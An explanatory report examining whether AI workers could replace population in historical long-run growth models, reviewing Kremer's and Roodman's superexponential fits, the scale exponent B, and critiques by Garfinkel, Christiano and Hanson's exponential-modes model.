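# Whether AI Workers Can Take the Place of Population in Growth Models Fitted to History

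## The argument from past population growth to future AI growth

Models of very long-run growth use a few equations to describe how the human economy expanded over thousands of years. In an influential family of these models, growth comes from a population loop, in which more people have more ideas, ideas raise output, and higher output supports more people. Several researchers have used these models to argue that artificial intelligence could make the world economy grow about ten times faster than it does now, because AI systems could take the place of people in the loop. But economists built the models to explain a world without AI, so using them to forecast an economy of AI workers needs a justification. An AI worker here means an AI system that, together with the hardware that runs it, does the work of one person.

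The literature behind the argument is small. Kremer (1993), in *Population Growth and Technological Change*, tested the feedback loop between population and technology against population estimates going back a million years. Roodman (2020), in *On the probability distribution of long-term changes in the growth rate*, fitted a related equation to world economic output since 10,000 BCE. Davidson (2021), in *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?*, explicitly extended the argument to AI, and Erdil and Besiroglu (2023), in *Explosive Growth from AI Automation*, reviewed the case for this extension and nine counterarguments. The extension is the substitution step, which replaces the population term in a growth model fitted to history with a stock of AI workers, in the expectation that the past acceleration will return.

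### What the forecast is about

Gross world product (GWP) is the value of all the goods and services the world produces in a year. It equals population multiplied by average income, so it can double through growth in population, average income, or both. GWP was about $118 trillion in 2025, according to World Bank figures in FRED's *Gross Domestic Product for World*. The International Monetary Fund expects it to grow by 3.1 percent in 2026, after 3.5 percent in 2025, according to The Korea Times' *IMF raises its forecast for world growth this year* (2026). At 3.1 percent a year, GWP would double in about 23 years.

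Davidson defines explosive growth as GWP growth above 30 percent a year, which doubles the economy in less than three years. Erdil and Besiroglu use the same threshold but measure growth from the highest level GWP has ever reached, so a quick rebound from a disaster does not count. Open Philanthropy, the grant-making organisation where Roodman and Davidson did this work, used electrification to illustrate the scale in a post for general readers. Britain and the United States took from 1880 to 1950 to bring electricity to their factories and homes. At ten times the pace, this would have taken seven years.

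### Why doubling everything more than doubles output

The usual explanation for why more people would make an economy grow faster, and not just make it bigger, goes back to the economist Paul Romer. It relies on ideas being non-rival, which means that any number of people can use an idea at once without using it up. Machines and working hours are rival, since a machine in one factory is not available to the factory next door.

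Jones (2019), in *Paul Romer*, illustrates this consequence with a computer factory. A firm that wants to double its production can build an identical factory across the street and staff it with equivalent workers. It does not have to reinvent the computer, because both factories can use the same design. If each factory makes 1,000 computers a week, the two make 2,000 without any new ideas. If engineers then find a design that doubles each worker's output, the two factories make 4,000, so doubling workers, equipment and ideas has quadrupled output.

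Economists call this property increasing returns, meaning that doubling all the inputs considered more than doubles output. Let A be the stock of ideas, X all the rival inputs, and F(A, X) the output they produce together. Since adding the second factory doubles output without any new ideas, F(A, 2X) = 2F(A, X). If more knowledge is useful, then F(2A, 2X) > 2F(A, X). Output quadruples only if the better design doubles what each factory produces, but any improvement is enough for the inequality to hold.

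Jones also explains why the number of people matters. One more computer makes one worker more productive, but one new idea, such as the first spreadsheet program, can do so for any number of workers. Income per person therefore depends on the total stock of ideas, not on ideas per head, so everyone benefits when a larger population adds more to the stock.

Increasing returns make growth accelerate only if the inputs are accumulable, Davidson's term for inputs that increase faster as output rises. Capital is accumulable because people invest part of what they produce in new machines and buildings, but land mostly is not. Many standard growth models take the size of the workforce from outside sources, such as United Nations projections, so output in the model cannot change the number of workers. Models of the very long run instead make population accumulable. This is plausible where food is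 scarce, since more output then means more food, which keeps more people alive. Because people come up with ideas, technology becomes accumulable too.

Open Philanthropy illustrated the resulting loop with invented numbers. In its example, every 100 new ideas, such as better ways to farm or avoid disease, let the population double. A small early population might need 3,000 years to have its first 100 ideas. The doubled population has more people thinking, so the next 100 take 1,000 years, and the 100 after that take 300.

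The same thing happens with output when every input can be accumulated. In *Modeling the Human Trajectory*, a less technical companion to the paper on growth rates, Roodman (2020) starts with one unit each of labor, capital, skills and technology, which together produce one unit of output a year. Over a generation, reinvestment adds one unit to each input. Doubling labor, capital and skills doubles output, and doubling technology doubles it again, so output goes from 1 to 4. With four times as much to reinvest, each input gains four units in the next generation, tripling from 2 to 6. Output then grows ninefold (3 × 3), from 4 to 36, compared with fourfold in the first generation.

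In the example, a unit of output yields the same amount of technology in every generation. Real research is probably less productive, since researchers may find the easy ideas first and need more effort for each later advance. Whether growth accelerates depends on the returns to research, which are how much technology improves when research effort rises, after allowing for ideas becoming harder to find. If these returns are low enough, growth does not accelerate. However, in Roodman's equations, output can still accelerate when the returns to investment in technology fall to some extent, because the other inputs are growing too.

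### Exponential and superexponential growth

Exponential growth has a constant percentage rate, so every doubling takes the same time. In superexponential growth the percentage rate rises, so each doubling takes less time than the one before. The long record of GWP looks superexponential. Roodman puts GWP at $1.6 billion in 10,000 BCE, when 4 million people lived on about $400 a year each, and at about $74 trillion in 2019. (Both figures are in 1990 dollars adjusted for purchasing power, so they are not comparable with the World Bank's $118 trillion.) The early figure is little more than an informed guess, but it implies about 15.5 doublings in 12,000 years. At a constant growth rate, each doubling would have taken nearly 800 years, but the most recent took only 19 years, from 2000 to 2019.

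One equation covers both kinds of growth:

growth rate = s · y^B

Here y is the size of the economy or the population, and s is a constant that sets the general pace. The scale exponent, B, measures how strongly the growth rate rises with size. If B is zero, y^B is always 1, so the growth rate is always s and growth is exponential. If B is greater than zero, a larger economy grows at a higher percentage rate. Kremer's simplest model, in which the growth rate of population is proportional to population, has B = 1. Roodman's preferred estimate for GWP is B = 0.55.

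Take that last value and let the economy double. Its growth rate is now 2^0.55 ≈ 1.46 times what it was, a rise of about 46 percent. The next doubling therefore takes 1/1.46 ≈ 0.68 as long as the previous one. If the first takes 100 years, those that follow take about 68, 47, 32, 22 and 15 years. The gap from exponential growth soon becomes enormous:

| Doublings completed | Size of economy (start = 1) | Years elapsed, exponential | Years elapsed, B = 0.55 |
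|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 100 | 100 |
| 3 | 8 | 300 | 215 |
| 6 | 64 | 600 | 283 |
| 10 | 1,024 | 1,000 | 308 |
| No limit | Infinite | Never | 315 |

The bottom row comes from summing a geometric series. Each doubling takes 0.683 times as long as the one before, so infinitely many doublings take a finite time, here 100/(1 − 0.683), or about 315 years. In general, an economy that obeys the equation and now grows at rate g reaches infinite size after 1/(B × g) years.

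No real economy can become infinite. Roodman takes the infinity as a sign that the equation loses accuracy beyond some range of sizes, and concludes only that some sort of economic explosion may come, most plausibly through AI. The forecast of explosive growth does not depend on the infinity. With B = 0.55, six doublings of the economy raise the growth rate almost tenfold, roughly from 3 percent to 30 percent.

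The equation's only variable is y. When y is GWP, the equation has no population term, and the role of population comes from the theory that justifies the equation. Davidson points out that Roodman's one-variable model corresponds to a larger model in which every input, including population, can be accumulated. A forecaster could extend the curve into a period when more output no longer brings more people, but the extension would then lack the mechanism that made the curve reasonable. The substitution step offers a new mechanism to replace it.

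### The argument in numbered premises

The argument has five premises.

1. Growth accelerated over most of history through the population loop. More people had more ideas, the ideas raised output, and the output supported more people.
2. Growth stopped accelerating because output no longer produced people. From about 1880, people in the richer countries had fewer children even as their incomes rose, so new ideas led to richer people instead of more people.
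3. Output can buy AI workers. A richer economy can pay for more chips, data centers and electricity, and so can run more AI systems.
4. AI workers produce ideas as people did. A larger stock of them makes more discoveries, just as a larger population once had more inventors.
5. Ideas still raise output in an economy where AI workers do the work.

Therefore, once AI workers can stand in for people, the loop closes again and growth will accelerate again.

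The first two premises are about history and work together. Income per person in the leading economies has grown by a steady 2 percent or so a year since about 1900, which seems to count against any model of ever-faster growth. But if the loop broke at about the time the acceleration ended, steady growth since then is what the theory would predict. The argument therefore needs premise 2, even though its conclusion is about the future.

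Each of the other three premises restores one link of the loop. Greater wealth is one way for output to increase the number of AI workers. Open Philanthropy describes another, in which ideas improve chips and software so that the same spending runs more AI systems, much as better farming let the same land feed more people. The premise about ideas is demanding because explosive growth would require AI to replace people in most jobs, including advanced scientific research, starting businesses, and running and upgrading factories. If some task essential to finding or applying ideas still required humans, the supply of humans could still limit growth.

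People often add a separate claim to these five, that the good fit of the historical models is itself evidence for the forecast. In Davidson's version, the models' poor performance after 1900 shows that one should trust them only when population is accumulable. Sufficiently advanced AI would make that assumption accurate again, and the models would then give a reason to expect explosive growth.

Someone could accept the feedback loop for AI without relying on this claim. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) describes such a loop without using ancient population figures. More capable AI raises output, and higher output funds computing power for experiments, training and running the systems, which makes AI more capable still. The output can even be the revenue of a single AI company. Whether the loop keeps accelerating on its own depends on the strength of each link.

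Conversely, a reader may find the population loop a convincing account of the past but doubt that AI workers would play the role that people did. Erdil and Besiroglu, who consider the case for explosive growth strong, put the odds of widespread automation followed by explosive growth this century at about even. They caution against high confidence in that figure, partly because the prediction extrapolates economic models to conditions in which they have not been tested against data.

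## How the population loop was fitted to historical data

The population loop implies that a larger population should grow at a higher percentage rate. Kremer derived this result from three assumptions and compared it with a million years of population estimates. Roodman later fitted a similar equation, with random shocks, to GWP. Both found a positive scale exponent, B, though Kremer's was about twice as large as Roodman's.

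### Kremer's model

The first assumption concerns output. People apply the technology they have to a fixed amount of land. If A is the level of technology, p the number of people, and all the land counts as one unit, then

output = A · p^α

Here α (alpha) is people's share in production, and land has the remaining share, 1 − α. Since α is less than 1, doubling the number of people on the same land less than doubles output, so income per person falls. Kremer calls one third a generous estimate of land's share, because landlords under sharecropping usually took less than half the crop. That makes α about two thirds.

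The second assumption comes from Thomas Malthus, the English economist who argued that population grows until it has used up any gain in living standards. Population rises when income per person is above a certain level and falls when it is below. This level is loosely called subsistence, although it can be higher than the bare physical minimum. In the simple version of the model, population adjusts instantly, so income per person always stays at this level.

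Suppose a better plough raises technology by 10 percent. Income rises by 10 percent too, and population grows until crowding on the land has pushed income back down. With α at two thirds, income falls only with the cube root of population, so this takes 1.1³ ≈ 1.33 times as many people. In general,

p = (A/ȳ)^(1/(1 − α))

where ȳ is the subsistence income. When land's share is one third, population grows three times as fast as technology in percentage terms.

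The assumption of constant income is crude but has some basis. Jones (1999), in *Was an Industrial Revolution Inevitable?*, describes thousands of years in which average living standards rose very little while technology improved and population grew a great deal. Ashraf and Galor (2011), in *Dynamics and Stagnation in the Malthusian Epoch*, identify the same pattern as the central hypothesis of Malthusian theory, which holds that before industrialization, better technology raised incomes only temporarily and eventually led to a larger population.

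Kremer's third assumption is about where technology comes from. Each person has the same chance of inventing something, however many other people there are, and everyone can use the invention because ideas are non-rival. The growth rate of technology is then

growth rate of A = g · p

where g is research productivity per person. If a population improves technology by 0.01 percent a year, a population twice as large improves it by 0.02 percent. The equation applies to the world as a whole, or to any region within which ideas spread. It does not imply that large countries grow faster than small ones. Belgium is rich, Kremer remarks, because it can use technology that people elsewhere invented.

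Putting the last two equations together gives

growth rate of p = g/(1 − α) · p

Population rises in proportion to technology, and technology's growth rate is proportional to population, so population's growth rate is also proportional to population. This is the superexponential equation with B = 1. If technology grew at a constant rate regardless of population, population in the same Malthusian economy would grow exponentially, at a rate that didn't depend on its size.

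### A million years of population estimates

Kremer tested the prediction on 37 growth rates, each an average over the interval between two estimates of world population. The first interval begins a million years ago with 125,000 people, and the last ends in 1990 with 5.3 billion. Estimates for dates after 200 BCE are based partly on historical sources such as Roman and Chinese censuses. Earlier estimates come from archaeology and anthropology, and their reliability is a separate question.

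The simplest test is to fit a straight line to population growth rates plotted against population. The slope is 0.52, so each additional billion people was associated with about half a percentage point more population growth a year. The line passes almost exactly through zero, as it should if the growth rate is proportional to population. For 1700, when there were 610 million people, it gives a growth rate of 0.32 percent, compared with 0.33 percent in the data. For 1960, it gives 1.6 percent, compared with an actual 2.0 percent. If land's share is one third, the slope implies that a billion people improved technology by about 0.17 percent a year.

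The line fits much worse in the distant past. In 5000 BCE, when the population was 5 million, a slope of 0.52 gives growth of roughly 0.003 percent a year, but the rate in the data is 0.034 percent, more than ten times as high. This error hardly affects the regression because both rates are so close to zero. Kremer defends giving such errors little weight, arguing that the early growth rates were certainly tiny, even if their exact values are very uncertain.

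A straight line assumes that B is 1. Kremer then dropped this restriction and estimated the exponent along with the other constants:

| Growth rates included | Weighted by length of interval | Unweighted |
|---|---|---|
| All, up to 1980 | 1.03 (0.08) | 1.43 (0.12) |
| Up to 1960 | 1.22 (0.11) | 0.91 (0.10) |

The numbers in brackets are standard errors. The true value should usually lie within about two standard errors of the estimate. Kremer stopped some of the regressions at 1960 because the last two growth rates may already reflect the fall in birth rates. The weighted estimates are more sensible, since an average over thousands of years varies less by chance than an average over ten. But the four estimates differ by more than their standard errors would suggest. Kremer advises treating them with caution, because a fairly wide range of exponents fits the data almost equally well.

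In 1960 von Foerster, Mora and Amiot, in *Doomsday*, fitted an accelerating curve to world population and found that it reached infinity on Friday, 13 November 2026. They used 24 estimates covering about 2,000 years, according to IBTimes UK's *Another Doomsday?* (2026), and actual population began to fall behind their curve around 1993. Kremer later added the economic theory and a much longer record to this approach.

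A single exponent may not describe the whole period. Yakovenko (2025), in *Imminent Peak of World Population and CO2 Emissions*, used population data from 10,000 BCE to 2023 and found that growth was exponential at first, gradually became faster than exponential, and followed the curve for B = 1 only from about 1700.

### Roodman's model with random shocks

Kremer's regression treats each growth rate as the value from the equation plus a separate error. But in an accelerating system, shocks have lasting effects. A plague that kills a third of the population also removes a third of the people who might have had ideas, which slows later growth, while a lucky early invention speeds it up. How much these effects build up depends on the time between estimates, which ranges from 5,000 years to less than ten in Roodman's GWP series.

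Roodman therefore puts chance into the growth process itself. Informally, the equation is

growth rate = s · y^B + δ + random shock

The constant δ (delta) covers gains or losses that happen at the same percentage rate whatever the size of the economy, such as equipment wearing out. The exact version is a stochastic differential equation, which describes change over infinitely short steps when part of each step is random:

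dY = (s · Y^(1+B) + δ · Y) dt + σ · √(Y · Y^(1+B)) dW

Y is GWP, dt is a tiny step in time, dW is the random part of the step, and σ (sigma) sets the size of the shocks. Roodman chose this form for the random term because it makes the equation solvable, meaning that a formula gives the probability of every possible GWP at any later date, given GWP today. A computer can then search for the values of s, B, δ and σ that make the recorded series most probable, taking each observation as the starting point for the next.

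Roodman generated artificial histories with a known B of 0.552 and used both methods to estimate B from each one. The estimates from Kremer's simpler method had a standard deviation of 0.136, while those from the new method had a standard deviation of 0.05. The comparison favours the new method by design, because the artificial histories came from Roodman's own equation, but it shows how much precision Kremer's method loses if history follows that equation.

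For the early millennia, the income figures behind the GWP series are mostly assumption. Roodman starts from $400 in 10,000 BCE, uses published estimates for the years 1 and 1000, and fills in the gaps by assuming that income rose and fell with population. In the resulting series, GWP had grown about 49-fold by the year 1 and population 42-fold, so nearly all the early growth in GWP comes from population growth. Most of the population estimates before 1900 also come from the same atlas that Kremer used. For this period, the GWP fit is therefore close to a second analysis of Kremer's data and adds little independent evidence.

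Roodman's preferred estimate of B, 0.55, has a standard error of 0.05 and uses 35 observations from 10,000 BCE to 2019. The starting date leaves out the time before language, when innovations may have spread no faster than the descendants of the people who made them. After 1950, the preferred sample includes only about one observation per decade, because short-term fluctuations in annual figures could hide the long-run tendency.

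These choices affect the estimate of B more than one would expect from its standard error. With annual data after 1950, B falls to 0.43. Adding three older estimates, which go back a million years, gives 0.52 with the annual data and 0.63 without. A statistical test still rejects plain exponential growth in all four samples.

Roodman also fitted the model to population alone and obtained B = 0.56, about half of Kremer's 1.03. Roodman's series starts later and runs to 2019, so it includes nearly three more decades of slowing population growth. This and the different statistical method may contribute to the gap. When population doubles, its growth rate roughly doubles under Kremer's exponent but rises by just under 50% under Roodman's.

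The same model fails for income per person. The best fit to world income per person has B = 1.7, and in the typical simulation income becomes infinite before 6600 BCE. Income was flat for too long and then rose too suddenly for one smooth equation to describe both periods. The model works for GWP largely because population makes up so much of the early record.

### How well the GWP model fits

Roodman simulated 10,000 alternative histories starting from 10,000 BCE. At most dates, actual GWP lies between the 40th and 60th percentiles of the simulations. This is weaker evidence for the model than it sounds, because the simulated histories differ enormously. In a sample of twenty that Roodman plotted, one explodes by 3000 BCE and others have not exploded by 5000 CE. Roodman also fitted the model to actual history, so it is not surprising that actual history falls near the middle of the simulations.

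A more demanding test checks the model's predictions one step at a time. For each observation, Roodman calculated its percentile in the distribution that the model predicts from the previous observation. If the model is right, these percentiles should be spread evenly from 0 to 100, and each should be independent of the one before. They are consistent with an even spread, though perhaps only because there are so few observations. But the test rejects independence (p = 0.007), because high percentiles tend to follow high ones, and low percentiles tend to follow low ones.

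The runs coincide with recognisable periods. Roodman also refitted the model using only the data from before each observation, then forecast that observation. GWP in 1820 was at the 95th percentile of the forecasts, and 1870 and 1913 were also above the 90th. Growth as fast as the industrial revolution's was therefore unlikely under the model fitted to data up to 1700. In the fit to the full series, the percentiles decline with every observation from 1960 onwards, and the four forecast percentiles since 1990 are all low.

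Roodman's published estimates and data are enough to compare the growth rates directly. The figures in this table are this report's own calculations from them. The third column shows the growth rate the preferred equation gives for an economy of the size in the second column.

| Period | GWP at start (billions of 1990 dollars) | Growth rate from the equation, at start | Actual average growth rate |
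|---|---|---|---|
| 1–1000 | 78 | 0.16% | 0.04% |
| 1700–1820 | 397 | 0.40% | 0.52% |
| 1870–1913 | 1,128 | 0.7% | 2.1% |
| 1960–1970 | 8,407 | 2.2% | 5.0% |
| 1990–2000 | 27,133 | 4.1% | 3.1% |
| 2010–2019 | 53,704 | 6.0% | 3.6% |

The equation predicts growth that is too fast for the first millennium, much too slow for the century and a half after 1820, and too fast again for recent decades. Actual growth was still well above the predicted rate in the 1960s, but later fell below it because the predicted rate kept rising with GWP and actual growth did not. At the GWP of 2019, the equation predicts growth of about 7 percent a year, roughly twice the actual rate of the preceding decade. This helps explain why the median projected date of infinite GWP is as early as 2047.

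The random term also has a weakness. To keep the equation solvable, Roodman used B to set both the size of the shocks and the speed of growth, and he acknowledges that this may misstate how random history has been. By similar arithmetic, the fitted values imply that chance alone would typically move GWP by about 10 percent a year at its 2019 level, but in Roodman's annual figures GWP has fallen only once since 1950, by 0.7 percent in 2009. Shocks this large make the predicted ranges very wide, so recent growth can be half the expected rate and still count as only moderately unusual.

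### What the value of B leaves undetermined

Even a perfect fit would determine B and little else about the loop. The reason is that B combines several separate quantities, and the equation for technology in Kremer's simple model fixes most of them by assumption. It supposes that each person adds the same percentage to technology no matter how advanced technology already is. The economist Charles Jones had objected that this would make technology grow ever faster as population rises, and that productivity growth after the Second World War did no such thing. Kremer therefore also used a more general equation, which one can write as

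growth rate of A = g · p^ψ · A^(−θ)

The exponent ψ (psi) measures how strongly the number of people affects the pace of technology. It is below 1 if people duplicate one another's work, and above 1 if they benefit from contact and specialisation. The exponent θ (theta) measures how much harder ideas become to find as technology advances. The simple model has ψ = 1 and θ = 0.

In the Malthusian economy, A is proportional to p^(1 − α), since technology determines how many people the land can support. Replacing A in the equation turns A^(−θ) into p^(−θ(1 − α)), and the growth rate of population becomes proportional to p^B, with

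B = ψ − θ(1 − α)

Income is constant in this model, so GWP grows at the same rate as population and the same B applies to both. Historical data on either one can show the value of ψ − θ(1 − α), but not the values of its separate parts.

The returns to research are the ratio ψ/θ. To see why, suppose the number of researchers doubles and stays doubled. Technology then advances faster, each advance makes the next one harder, and in the long run technology ends up 2^(ψ/θ) times as high as it would have been. The two examples below are again the author's own arithmetic, with α = 2/3 and Roodman's B of 0.55:

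| ψ | θ | B = ψ − θ/3 | Returns to research, ψ/θ | Long-run effect on technology of doubling research effort |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.35 | 0.55 | 0.74 | 1.7 times as high |
| 0.65 | 0.30 | 0.55 | 2.17 | 4.5 times as high |

Both worlds would have produced the same population history. In the first, returns to research diminish sharply, but population growth still accelerates because each 1% improvement in technology supports about 3% more people. In the second, research is far more productive. With these values of α and B, the returns to research could be any number above one third. More generally, a positive B shows only that ψ/θ is greater than land's share in production, 1 − α. A more precise estimate of B would not help determine the returns to research.

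Land's share is also uncertain. Kremer points out that it might be only 0.1 if the model also includes capital. The first example's θ of 1.35 would then correspond to returns to research of about 0.5 instead of 0.74.

The curve does not even show that population affects technology. Kremer considers a rival model in which ψ is zero, so that technology speeds up by itself and population follows. With θ = −3, each advance makes the next one easier, B is again 1, and the model produces the same population history. Kremer rejects this model on other evidence. It implies that doubling the level of technology multiplies its growth rate by eight, but technology roughly doubled in the decades after the Second World War and its growth rate did not rise by anything close to that. Kremer also compared regions that rising seas had cut off from one another and found that those with larger populations developed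 more technology.

Kremer needed modern data to separate ψ from θ, and followed a suggestion from the economist Robert Lucas. If population grows at a steady rate n that does not depend on technology, then in the long run technology grows at (ψ/θ) · n. Kremer took productivity growth of 2 percent a year and population growth of 1 percent as typical of modern advanced economies, so ψ/θ = 2. Together with B = 1, this gives ψ = 6/5 and θ = 3/5.

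Repeating the calculation with Roodman's B of 0.55 gives ψ = 0.66 and θ = 0.33, again with returns to research of 2. The ratio depends only on the two modern growth rates, not on the million years of population data. Roodman also converts B into a figure for the returns to investment in technology, but he assumes values for the other parameters in a model with more inputs.

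## Whether growth before 1900 came from the loop or from separate jumps

B can be positive even if growth jumped once instead of accelerating gradually. Suppose the world had no growth before 1700 and steady growth of 2 percent a year afterwards. A regression would still put B above zero, because growth was faster when the economy was larger. Garfinkel (2020), in *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?*, uses this example to explain why a fit that includes the industrial revolution can't show whether the revolution continued an old trend or broke with it.

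The first premise therefore depends mostly on what happened earlier. If the population loop was at work, growth should already have been speeding up for thousands of years. Garfinkel calls the alternative a phase transition, in which growth was slow until some barrier fell and then rose to a higher rate within a few centuries. He concluded that the evidence fits a one-off transition at least as well as a long acceleration, though the data are too poor for much confidence in either.

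### Growth before the industrial revolution

Kremer's population figures for 10,000 BCE to 1900 come from an atlas by Colin McEvedy and Richard Jones. Garfinkel traced the figures before 400 BCE to a single speculative paragraph in a book published decades earlier. McEvedy and Jones were open about how hypothetical their early numbers were, and Open Philanthropy quotes their defence: "we haven't just pulled numbers out of the sky. Well, not often." For the time before farming, researchers have often estimated population by multiplying the inhabited area by the population density of modern hunter-gatherers. Such estimates rise whenever people settle a new continent, whether or not technology has improved.

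Kremer argues that bad data would probably hide the loop rather than create it. If an estimate is too low, population looks small at that date and then seems to grow quickly, so random errors make small populations appear to grow faster, the opposite of what the loop predicts. McEvedy and Jones also seem to have pictured history differently, with population jumping after a major change such as farming and then leveling off.

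Kremer cites averages over very long periods as evidence that growth sped up before the industrial revolution. Population grew by 0.037 percent a year from 10,000 BCE to the year 1, and by 0.073 percent a year from then until 1600. But this doubling depends on the estimate of 170 million people in the year 1. If the true number was 255 million, the rates become 0.042 and 0.047 percent, and most of the acceleration disappears.

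The evidence for acceleration also depends on the starting date. In Kremer's table, population hardly grew between 10,000 and 5000 BCE. From 4000 BCE to the year 1, it grew by an average of 0.080 percent a year, slightly faster than in the next sixteen centuries. The typical population was about nine times as large in the later period, so if the loop were driving growth, the growth rate should have more than tripled, even with Roodman's exponent of 0.55.

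Garfinkel's regressions support the same conclusion. He fitted the growth equation to population figures starting in 10,000 BCE, adding later dates one at a time. B was not significantly above zero until the data reached about 1750. With data up to 1700, the confidence interval for B ran from roughly −0.2 to 0.5. Kremer's value of 1 is well outside that range, and Roodman's is just outside it. When Garfinkel gave longer intervals more weight, B was significantly positive for most end dates, but mainly because of the single growth rate for 10,000 to 5000 BCE. Farming began in that period, so one jump could account for the result. In Kremer's weighted regressions, population had a significant effect at every end date after 4000 BCE, but his series also includes the change from hunting to farming.

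Radiocarbon-dated remains, such as charcoal and human bones, provide separate evidence, because researchers treat more remains from a period as a sign of more people. In many of the regional series Garfinkel looked at, population jumps within a few thousand years and then stays flat or declines. Researchers often attribute the jump to intensive farming. Growth during these jumps was about as fast as the estimated growth of world population from 1 to 1500 CE, when there were far more people. However, Garfinkel worked from published graphs and did no statistical analysis of his own. He put the chance that these series are useless for this question at about one in three.

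More recent archaeological work doesn't clearly favour either side. *A model of long-term population growth* reports that populations on nearly every continent, whether or not they farmed, went through long periods of roughly exponential growth separated by recessions and long plateaus. *Positive feedbacks in deep-time transitions of human populations* instead describes repeated waves of accelerating growth, probably driven by feedback between population and innovation, and treats industrial growth as the same process powered by fossil fuels. If that is right, the loop could have operated in each region without making world growth accelerate steadily.

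### Replies from Christiano and Roodman

Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, agreed in the comments on Garfinkel's review that the figures for 1 to 1500 CE are too noisy to show much, but disagreed that this favours separate jumps. He compared Roodman's model with one made of three exponentials, for hunting, farming and industry. The three-exponential model needs three growth rates and two dates for the changes between them, so it can fit many more possible histories, and a good fit is weaker evidence for it. Christiano also simulated continuous growth with random shocks and found that single runs often look like two unrelated curves joined together. The jumps in the archaeological series could also come from such shocks.

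Christiano's other argument is about the years after 1500, which have the best data. Growth kept rising over several centuries, and three exponentials fit that pattern very badly. He also thinks we should measure history in doublings of the economy instead of years, since the time until the next acceleration probably depends on how fast the economy is already growing. On this view, 1500 to 2000 is about as informative as the whole period from 10,000 BCE to 1500.

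Garfinkel replied that a phase transition need not look like a clean switch between two exponentials. New methods spread unevenly, so the world total could rise smoothly for centuries. The population figures for most of the world between 1500 and 1800 are still guesses, and these centuries were also unusual because maize and potatoes arrived from the Americas. Both crops grew on land that was poor for wheat or rice, which helped China's population surge. Yet by the estimates Garfinkel cites, Chinese income per person fell by about a quarter between 1600 and 1840, and the industrial sector shrank by half. In Kremer's simple model, the extra people would still count as evidence of faster invention.

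Roodman objected that Garfinkel's review mostly tested whether B equals 1. Any B above zero gives superexponential growth, so rejecting 1 doesn't reject the loop. Garfinkel agreed that whether B is above zero is the more important question. He had used 1 partly because it is far enough from zero for rough archaeological graphs to provide some evidence about it.

Roodman also asked what it means to say that a model fits. Suppose that

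population = f(t) + e

where f is some curve over time and e is the error. If e can be anything, every curve fits, even the outline of the Manhattan skyline. A claim of good fit becomes testable only with a stated error process, such as errors that are independent from one date to the next. If a curve goes flat in 1950 while population keeps growing, for example, all the later errors are positive, and this shows that the curve has the wrong shape. Garfinkel conceded that he had never stated what would count as confirmation.

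The same standard counts against Roodman's own model, since its consecutive errors tend to fall on the same side. He accepts that growth may have accelerated in episodes, but he knows of no simple equations that generate such episodes from the current state of the economy. A plain sum of exponentials implies that the industrial economy was already growing thousands of years ago, when it was too small to notice.

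### Hanson's exponential modes

The most developed model of separate jumps is by the economist Robin Hanson. Hanson (1998), in *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes*, fits world output over two million years with a few modes, each growing at its own constant rate. To let the change between two modes be sudden or gradual, Hanson combines their outputs x and y as

total output = (x^a + y^a)^(1/a)

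With a = 1 this is a simple sum. A higher a makes the change more sudden, and an a near zero makes it very slow. Hanson's preferred version has three modes:

| Mode | Doubling time | When it becomes the larger part | a for the change to this mode |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hunting | 224,000 years | 2,000,000 BCE | – |
| Farming | 909 years | 4856 BCE | 2.4 |
| Industry | 6.3 years | 2020 CE | 0.094 |

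The change to farming was sharp, which makes sense if farmers and hunters competed for the same land. Industry and farming helped each other, so the change to industry has been slow.

Hanson reports an average error of 1.7 percent for the three-mode model, compared with 10 percent for the best simple accelerating curve. But the model requires eight fitted constants, and from 10,000 BCE the output series relies on the same population atlas that Kremer used. The model has also since overestimated growth. In 2020, halfway through its change to industry, it gives a rate of about 5.5 percent a year, the average of the old and new rates, while conventional statistics put recent growth between 3 and 4 percent.

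Hanson suggests that the economy didn't grow faster earlier because a new mode of growth may require an economy of some minimum size, density or level of technology. Alternatively, a larger economy may have more chances to discover a new mode. Both explanations give size some role, but neither requires the population loop.

This model also allows another acceleration. Each past change cut the doubling time by a factor of more than 100. If the next one is similar, the economy would double every 1.3 to 2.3 weeks. The predicted date is much less certain, and falls in 1976, in 1996, or between 2067 and 2120, depending on which feature of past modes one assumes will repeat. Hanson mentions computers that replace most human labor as one possible cause, but he bases the forecast only on the pattern of earlier changes, and there are very few of them.

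### Five regions cut off from one another

Kremer's comparison of isolated regions tests the link between population and technology more directly. Rising seas separated the regions around the end of the last ice age, and Kremer assumed that they started with similar technology and populations proportional to their land area. If more people have more ideas, the larger regions should have pulled ahead by 1500, when Europeans had just restored contact with the Americas.

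| Region | Land area (million km²) | People per km² around 1500 | People per km² in Kremer's model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old World | 84 | 4.85 | 4.85 (used to set the model) |
| Americas | 38 | 0.36 | 0.056 |
| Australia | 7.7 | 0.026 | 0.034 |
| Tasmania | 0.068 | 0.018–0.074 | 0.031 |
| Flinders Island | 0.0068 | 0 | – |

Technology followed the same order as land area. The Old World was the most advanced, followed by the Americas, which had farming, cities and elaborate calendars. Mainland Australians were hunters and gatherers, but had boomerangs, spear-throwers and polished stone tools that the Tasmanians lacked. The last inhabitants of Flinders, a small island near Tasmania, died out about 4,000 years after the sea isolated them. If technology had nothing to do with initial population, there would be a 1 in 24 chance of the first four regions falling in this order, or 1 in 120 with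 Flinders included.

These odds only rule out chance as the explanation for the ranking. Larger landmasses differ in other ways too, such as having more wild plants and animals to domesticate. Jared Diamond, whose article *Ten Thousand Years of Solitude* describes Tasmania's isolation, attributes Eurasia's lead to its size and shared climate, which made it easy to exchange crops, animals and ideas. Flinders Island adds little evidence because its population had died out, so it had to rank last.

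The model fits the ranking of the regions better than the sizes of the gaps between them. It puts density in the Americas at about a sixth of the actual figure, and it matches the Old World only if population affects growth about six times as strongly as in Kremer's regression for the whole world. Kremer points to differences in land quality and to the assumption that ideas spread instantly within each region. The comparison is reasonable evidence that population, or something that goes with it, affects technology. But it can't distinguish gradual acceleration from jumps, because the largest regions should also start farming first if farming needs a minimum scale.

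Evidence from smaller islands gives the link some further support. *Population size predicts technological complexity in Oceania* found that islands with smaller populations had simpler tools around the time of early European contact. Two earlier quantitative tests found no such relationship, but they used continental groups and lacked data on contact between groups. Small populations may also lose skills as well as invent less. The Tasmanians, for example, once made bone tools but later stopped. Such losses would make population matter for a reason that Kremer's simple model leaves out.

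### Other explanations of the industrial revolution

As far as Garfinkel can tell, most prominent economic historians see the industrial revolution as a change in how growth worked. One reason is that it happened in such a small part of the world. Beforehand, China had roughly 30 times as many people as Britain and comparable technology, but it made little technological progress while Britain industrialised.

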